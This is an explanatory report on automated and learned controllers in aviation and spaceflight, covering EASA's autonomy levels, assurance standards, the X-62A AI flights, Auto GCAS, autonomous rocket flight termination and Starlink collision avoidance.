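A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a human pilot would be at level 2B. A system in which one person oversees a fleet of drones and ends a flight after an alarm would be at level 3A. If the scale applied to space, a learned controller steering a probe near Jupiter would be at level 3B.

Level 3A leaves the final decision to a person, but only if the alert arrives, and a controller acting on a false reading may never send one. Alerts can also arrive together. Suppose one operator oversees 20 drones, each drone raises an alert every two hours on average, and each alert takes three minutes to resolve. The operator is then busy half the time on average. If the alerts are independent, the chance that another drone needs help before the operator finishes with the first is almost 40%. A thunderstorm would make that chance much higher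 because it could affect every drone at once.

EASA's 2024 guidance stopped at level 2 and left out reinforcement learning, the method used to train the controllers that have flown in space. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new edition that covers higher levels and reinforcement learning. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the new edition, describes two substitutes for a person who watches continuously. A remote human could step in after an alert, or an independent system could watch instead. The second closely resembles run-time assurance and raises the same question of whether the independent system has its own sensors.

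None of this is binding yet. EASA's first proposed AI rules, published in November 2025, cover levels 1 and 2 but leave reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

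### Two standards, one for the box and one for its contents

Regulators usually set the safety objective and leave the method to industry standards. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes how to limit the behavior of a complex function without certifying everything inside it. The first edition, in 2017, covered drones, and the 2021 edition extended the method to other aircraft.

F3269 puts the Simplex architecture into a form that a manufacturer can present to a regulator. If a neural network proposes a drone's flight path, for example, engineers have to develop the monitor, the switch and the backup controller as rigorously as the hazard requires, but can hold the network to a lower standard.

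The method works best when the danger has a boundary that trusted sensors can measure. For example, a monitor can easily check a height limit with an altimeter. Checking a network that decides from a camera image whether a field is free of people is much harder, because the monitor would need another reliable way to detect them.

The second standard covers the learned component itself. Two industry standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been developing it together since 2019 as ARP6983 and ED-324. It is part of an approach EASA calls learning assurance, in which developers show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the trained component works on data not used in training.

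Developers first declare the conditions in which the component must work. For a network that finds runways in camera images, these might include the weather, the height of the Sun and the types of runway markings. The developers must then show that the training data cover those conditions, test the network on separate images, and plan for conditions outside the declared range. This process is useful, but it can't reveal a condition that nobody thought to declare, such as the cliff on Hakuto-R's route.

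SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) had planned to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so the first edition will give engineers little help in certifying controllers like those that flew on InnoCube or Astrobee.

Manufacturers can proceed before every document is ready. By 2023, EASA was already applying its early guidance to individual projects on systems that support pilots and controllers. It did this through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that the ordinary rules do not cover.

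No certified aircraft is known to let a learned controller fly it unsupervised. Small drones that use neural networks to recognise obstacles mostly fly without an aircraft certificate. Regulators have certified conventional software to fly with nobody in charge, so the barrier to certification is the learning rather than the absence of a human. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, can choose an airport, fly there and land a light aircraft if the pilot collapses. Its safety case is much easier to make than that of a system meant to replace a healthy pilot, because it takes over when the alternative is an aircraft with no working pilot.

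### Learned pilots on the X-62A

Military test aircraft are outside the civil rules, and learned controllers have had far more freedom on one of them, the X-62A. It is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified so that its software can imitate other aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023, it made 21 test flights under AI control for DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

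The learned agent's commands pass through the aircraft's experimental control system, which disconnects automatically if the aircraft exceeds preset limits. Safety pilots on board can also switch the agent off. In either case, a pilot then flies the aircraft with its ordinary controls.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA reported that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. The agents had behaved somewhat differently in the first flights than in simulation, but without major problems.

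The 21 flights are impressive evidence that a learned controller can fly a fast aircraft through violent manoeuvres, but weaker evidence of how rarely it makes a dangerous mistake. Even if all 21 had passed without intervention, they would rule out only failure rates above about 13% per flight, with 95% confidence. DARPA's statement covers only the dogfights, not all 21 flights.

The safety pilots could not have prevented every accident either. Two aircraft 610 metres apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour would collide in about 1.1 seconds, far less than the roughly eight seconds the 737 MAX crews took to respond. At close range, the automatic limits and separation rules therefore have to prevent most collisions, while the pilots protect mainly against slower problems, such as an agent that flies steadily towards the edge of the test area.

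The upgrade planned for 2026 will give the X-62A a modern fighter radar. Radars can lose a target or report it late, so an agent that relies on one faces a harder test than an agent given the other aircraft's exact position. This should make the X-62A more useful for studying state-estimation errors, which caused many of the accidents with conventional software.

### What aviation has that deep space lacks

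The X-62A's engineers can test an agent in flight, land, study the recordings and fly a corrected version soon afterwards. Much of aviation's safety depends on conditions like these, and most of them no longer hold when the vehicle is far away.

| Condition | Aviation | Deep space |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before a human can act on new data | None in the cockpit, about half a second through a high-orbit satellite | At least 6.2 minutes at Mars, almost nine hours at Pluto |
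| Place to stop | A runway, rarely more than a few hours away | Often only a stable attitude or orbit |
| Experience with the design | Up to millions of flight hours | Often a single spacecraft |
| Learning from a fault | Engineers can inspect the aircraft and correct the whole fleet | Operators have only the data that the spacecraft sends back |

Having a runway within reach limits how long an imperfect fallback has to work. Regulators require special approval before a twin-engined airliner may fly a route that takes it more than an hour's flight on one engine from a suitable airport. The longest approval is for just over six hours. Even then, the remaining engine and a tired crew have to keep going only until landing, while a spacecraft's safe mode may have to last two weeks.

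A large fleet makes it possible to find rare faults and to use what one crew learns to protect the next, as Airbus did with its new instructions after Qantas 72. If 100 drones each fly 1,000 hours a year without a particular failure, their operator can conclude after one year that the failure happens less often than about once in 33,000 hours. A team with one spacecraft would need more than a decade of continuous operation to collect the same evidence, and the mission might end before then.

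Spacecraft operators have one advantage over pilots when a fault develops slowly, because they can call in specialists, compare the data with a replica on the ground and debate the answer. The New Horizons team had three days to work while their spacecraft coasted safely, whereas the crew of Air France 447, who were at the controls, had less than four and a half minutes.

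## What changes when a built-in rule replaces a human on the same task?

Onboard software now decides when to pull a fighter aircraft out of a dive, when to destroy a rocket that has gone off course, and when to move a satellite out of another's way. These decisions used to depend on a person acting in time. Each task has records from both human control and automatic rules, but they are rarely good enough to compare the two directly.

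### Pulling up at the last moment

A pilot who blacks out or becomes disoriented can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page, citing US Air Force statistics, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Earlier protection relied on warnings, which cannot help an unconscious pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on US F-16s since 2014, takes over the controls instead. It is a switching design with the pilot as the primary controller.

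The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now, and compares it with a profile of the ground ahead drawn from stored elevation data. When the path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity (5 G) until it is clear of the terrain, according to Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. The pilot then gets control back.

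The height that a recovery needs depends on speed and dive angle. At a constant speed v, an aircraft diving at angle γ and pulling n G loses

height = (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

before it levels out, where g is 9.8 m/s². At 250 metres per second, a 45-degree dive and a 5-G pull, this comes to about 450 metres. If the aircraft first needs a second to roll upright, it falls another 177 metres, so the recovery must begin at least 630 metres above the ground.

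A warning has to come earlier than an automatic response because the pilot needs time to react. A pilot who takes three seconds to react would need the warning at about 1,160 metres, but a pilot attacking a target on the ground may deliberately dive lower than that, so the warning would sound on many flights where nothing was wrong. Software that reacts at once can wait until the pilot has almost no other way to avoid hitting the ground.

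To measure how long the collision avoidance software could wait before acting, engineers had test pilots fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached the limit of their own comfort, and rate their anxiety (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). The "nuisance budget" is the time between the pilot's pull-up and the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground. If a pilot would pull up with 1.5 seconds to spare, the software can act during those 1.5 seconds without seeming premature.

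### Why preventing the crash comes third

The designers ranked three requirements, which Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* sets out:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed its limits or the pilot's, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must still be able to fly low, use weapons and keep close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

Putting the prevention of crashes into the ground last among Auto GCAS's priorities makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. A version that could prevent every such crash, but intervened so often that a third of pilots turned it off, would prevent about 67% of them. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in the historical record, which is better as long as pilots leave the system on. In interviews with 15 test pilots, Lyons and colleagues found that avoiding false alarms did more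 than anything else to earn the pilots' trust.

Pilots who believe that Auto GCAS will always save them may fly more aggressively, but the system was designed for pilots who fly as they did before it existed.

### Ten seconds over Arizona

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 blacked out during a turn at nearly 9 G. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet (5,200 metres) to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, according to Hobbs and colleagues. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover, when he was at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, and cockpit warnings sounded too. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student woke during the manoeuvre and pulled back on the stick as well.

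The instructor had a clear view, a working radio and almost no signal delay. He recognised the danger several seconds before the software acted, but he could not move the other aircraft's controls.

A crash in April 2018 shows that even an alert observer can be too late. A pilot with the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team, blacked out in a steep dive at about 3,500 feet above the ground, falling at some 640 feet per second. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, recovery was impossible below 2,300 feet at that dive angle, which left about two seconds for anyone to act. The pilot began to pull up at about 400 feet, and the safety officer on the ground radioed "recover" just as the aircraft hit. The crash does not count for or against Auto GCAS without evidence that the system was on board and switched on.

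### How many pilots has it saved?

Lockheed Martin has the highest published count of F-16 saves, at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports either one or three saves for the F-22, depending on the source.

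The disagreement is over what counts as a save. In a 2016 incident, the software only sounded an alert and the pilot pulled up by hand. The Air Force Safety Center counted it because the pilot was disoriented and had not noticed how low the aircraft was. Lockheed Martin followed another Defense Department office and did not count it. The F-22's version also uses a fixed minimum height chosen by the pilot instead of the terrain below, so its activation is weaker evidence that a crash was about to happen.

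In other cases, it is clearer that the automatic system prevented a crash. Two F-16 pilots blacked out over Nevada in 2020 and regained consciousness during the automatic pull-up. The Safety Center concluded that the pilots would have acted too late to avoid crashing, according to Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*.

The Air Force once predicted that Auto GCAS would save 10 lives over the F-16 fleet's remaining service, and the number of lives credited to it has already passed that. Either the forecast was low or the count includes some pilots who would have recovered anyway. To tell which, analysts would need to compare crashes per flight hour before and after the system arrived, for similar aircraft and flying. The programme had this problem from the start. Pete Mapes, the Air Force physician who revived it after 2003, told Shapiro that the earlier accident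 study was unusable because it had no flying hours to compare the crashes with.

The published counts also leave out unwanted activations. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, which puts the failure rate below about 0.18% with 95% confidence. Those tests checked whether a recovery works once it starts, but not how often the system would start one needlessly in ordinary service. Thuloweit mentions that the Air Force's test squadron was still testing fixes for problems found in the field.

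The most obvious losses the system did not prevent were of aircraft that lacked it. Taiwan lost an F-16V in January 2026, before its fleet had the system. Taipei Times (2026) reported that installation would begin that summer and finish before the end of 2028.

The case for the system is strong even without a clean before-and-after comparison, because an unconscious pilot can't exercise any judgement for the rule to replace. A conscious pilot can override the system, which preserves most of what a human adds. For example, the pilot may know that the position reading is wrong and that the hill the software calculates to be ahead is actually 5 kilometres away.

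### Who decides to destroy a rocket?

A range safety officer tracks a rocket from the ground and ends the flight if it threatens people. The officer's command may shut down the engines or set off charges that open the fuel tanks. This is supervised control, but the officer has very little time to act because the place where the wreckage would land moves much faster than the rocket.

If its engines stopped, a rocket climbing at 45 degrees at speed v would land v²/g ahead, ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature. At 3,000 metres per second, that is about 917 kilometres. If the rocket accelerates at 30 m/s² during the three seconds the officer takes to respond, its landing point moves another 56 kilometres. Planners have to draw the safety boundary far enough from any town to allow for this.

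An autonomous flight termination system moves the decision to end a flight from an officer on the ground to computers on the rocket. The computers use their own navigation sensors to calculate where the wreckage would fall. If that point crosses a boundary, or the rocket breaks another rule loaded before launch, they end the flight. This eliminates the delay from the officer's reaction time and the need for a radio link.

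Rocket Lab's first Electron launch, from New Zealand in May 2017, ended early because range safety officials depended on that link. Four minutes after lift-off, at an altitude of 224 kilometres, ground equipment temporarily lost contact with the rocket, and the officials ended the flight as their procedure required. NASA Watch's *Rocket Lab Completes Post-Flight Analysis* quotes the company's finding that the rocket was healthy and on its planned path, and the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017) reports that it had been on track to reach orbit.

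SpaceTech Asia reported that the contractor running the equipment had failed to switch on error correction, which repairs damaged radio data. Peter Beck, Rocket Lab's chief executive, blamed "an incorrect tick box". Data from Rocket Lab's own receiving equipment showed a normal flight.

The people who made this unwanted intervention were following a rule to end the flight if the data stopped for too long. The rule is sensible, since a rocket that nobody can track might be heading anywhere. A human with time to compare both sets of equipment might have let the rocket keep flying, but the procedure did not allow that discretion. An onboard system would not have been affected by the ground fault. Rocket Lab began flying with a fully autonomous system in December 2019.

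### Starship's late break-up

During the first flight of SpaceX's complete Starship, on 20 April 2023, several engines failed, and the rocket left its planned path and began to tumble. SpaceX said that the autonomous system then issued a destruct command and that all the detonators fired. But the rocket did not break up at once. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, put the delay at about 40 seconds.

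The rule had worked, but the explosives were not powerful enough to break up the vehicle promptly. An officer pressing a button at the same moment would have had the same result, so the failure is poor evidence against automating the decision. It strongly suggests that engineers have to test the whole chain from decision to effect. During a 40-second delay, a vehicle drifting sideways at 300 metres per second would travel 12 kilometres, which could carry it over a boundary even if the software had triggered the explosives before the vehicle got there.

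SpaceX strengthened the system before the next flight, in November 2023. After that flight's upper stage broke a safety rule, the system destroyed it.

Once a rocket with a fully autonomous system has left the ground, normally nobody can veto the system's decision, so engineers and regulators have to settle every exception before launch. A person can no longer spare a healthy rocket that the system would destroy, or hesitate over a dangerous one. Neither effect can be measured from these flights, because they involved different rockets and faults, and public records seldom show what an officer would have done in the system's place.

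### When a satellite should move

In low Earth orbit, the number of decisions makes human control difficult. Satellite operators traditionally receive a warning of a close approach, study it, plan a manoeuvre and send the commands. Between December 2025 and May 2026, SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres, or about 1,140 a day, according to the company's report to the US communications regulator (SpaceX (2026)). If each took an analyst one hour, SpaceX would need more than 140 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day.

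The onboard system compares an estimated probability of collision with a threshold. If the two satellites' position errors are equally likely in every direction, a simple approximation is

P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the predicted distance between the satellites at their closest, R is the sum of their radii (10 metres in the table) and σ is the typical error in d. SpaceX's threshold is 3 in 10 million, and it describes 1 in 10,000 as the industry standard.

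| Predicted miss | Typical error | Probability of collision | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 100 m | 7 in 10,000 | Move | Move |
| 400 m | 100 m | 1.7 in a million | Stay | Move |
| 500 m | 100 m | 2 in 100 million | Stay | Stay |
| 500 m | 1,000 m | 4 in 100,000 | Stay | Move |

The last two rows have the same predicted miss distance, but the poorer data make the calculated risk more than 2,000 times higher. If another operator claims an error of 100 metres when the true figure is 1,000, the software will follow its rule correctly and not move the satellite. SpaceX complains about understated errors like this, and about published paths that no satellite could follow.

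Almost every manoeuvre is unnecessary in hindsight. At the threshold risk of 3 in 10 million, satellites would have to make over three million manoeuvres, on average, to prevent one collision. If all 207,152 manoeuvres had been at that threshold, skipping all of them would have carried only about a 6% chance of a collision. Some were certainly riskier, so the true figure is higher. The low threshold is still reasonable because a small burn uses little fuel and a collision could scatter debris for years.

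### Does the number of manoeuvres measure safety?

| Six months ending | Starlink manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The first two figures come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and the third from Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. The number of manoeuvres quadrupled in 18 months, but this does not mean that orbit became four times as dangerous, because SpaceX kept launching satellites and lowered its threshold for manoeuvring during the steepest rise, as de Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. The latest rates, 36 manoeuvres a year for each older satellite and 46 for each newer one, adjust for the size of the network but not for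 the change in threshold.

There is also no human-run network of similar size to compare with SpaceX's. The company says it cannot compare its rate with other operators' because few of them have to report.

For the latest six months, SpaceX reported 22 events in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended.

| Cause | Events |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
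| New satellites that nobody had yet screened properly | 5 |
| An outage of the website that distributes collision warnings | 3 |
| Poor or missing predictions for a satellite that was manoeuvring | 2 |

That is about one failure for every 9,400 manoeuvres, a good record. SpaceX attributes all 22 failures to the data supplied to the rule, so a human analyst would have faced the same difficulty. But a wrong prediction that made an encounter look harmless might never appear in the table, because the satellite would not have manoeuvred.

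### Two satellites, two rules

A manoeuvre to avoid a collision between two satellites works only if the satellite that isn't making it behaves predictably. If one satellite is due to pass 100 metres above another, and each operator's software responds by raising its own satellite 300 metres, they will still pass 100 metres apart. To prevent this, someone has to decide beforehand which satellite moves.

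Before satellites avoided collisions automatically, the weak point was communication between their operators. In September 2019, the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite away from a Starlink satellite after the estimated collision risk passed 1 in 1,000. SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had stopped its operator from seeing the later messages.

Automatic manoeuvres also create a problem for other operators, who may be unable to predict them. In December 2021, China told the United Nations that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites that year. In the second case, it said, the satellite was manoeuvring continuously and the plan behind its manoeuvres was unknown. The United States replied that it had not found a significant risk of collision in either case. Even if that is right, the station's operators had to plan around a satellite without knowing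 where it would move next.

SpaceX now shares its satellites' predicted paths and agrees with other operators on who moves and when. If another satellite is passing through Starlink's orbits, its operator is usually responsible for avoiding a collision until shortly before the encounter. SpaceX then takes over and can move its own satellite if the risk is still too high. This arrangement is good because if one side fails to act, the other still has time to. It does not cover operators who share neither their plans nor a contact address, and SpaceX says that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither. SpaceX wants stricter reporting rules for its competitors, so its claims about their failings also need confirmation from them.

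SpaceX can change the threshold or hand responsibility to another operator. The other operator can make requests about a Starlink manoeuvre but cannot veto it. The built-in rule replaces an analyst who might have noticed that a published path was absurd, telephoned the satellite's owner and agreed on a plan. SpaceX still coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in six months, so it has kept some of that human work for difficult cases.

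### Harm in one sentence

Automation suits these three tasks partly because their designers can define the harm briefly, in quantities that the machine can measure or estimate.

| Task | What triggers the rule | Cost of an unnecessary intervention | When the rule acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground collision | The predicted recovery path touches the terrain | A spoiled manoeuvre and an annoyed pilot | At the last moment |
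| Errant rocket | The predicted landing point crosses a boundary | The rocket and its cargo | When it breaks a fixed limit |
| Satellite collision | The probability of collision exceeds a threshold | A little propellant and a less predictable orbit | At about one three-hundredth of the usual risk |

The rules act at such different times partly because an unnecessary intervention is more disruptive for some machines than for others. A fighter that pulled up at a 3-in-10-million risk of a crash would be useless for training, while a satellite that waited until the last moment would not have time to get clear with its weak thrusters. Copying a well-tested limit from one machine to another is therefore unsafe unless the consequences of acting and of waiting are also similar.

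A short definition also leaves out some value judgements on purpose. Auto GCAS does not assess whether an attack is worth the risk, and a termination system does not account for the value of the satellite on board. People made those decisions when they approved the flight. A rover told not to disturb anything scientifically important would have to determine what is important itself, and scientists on Earth might disagree about the answer.
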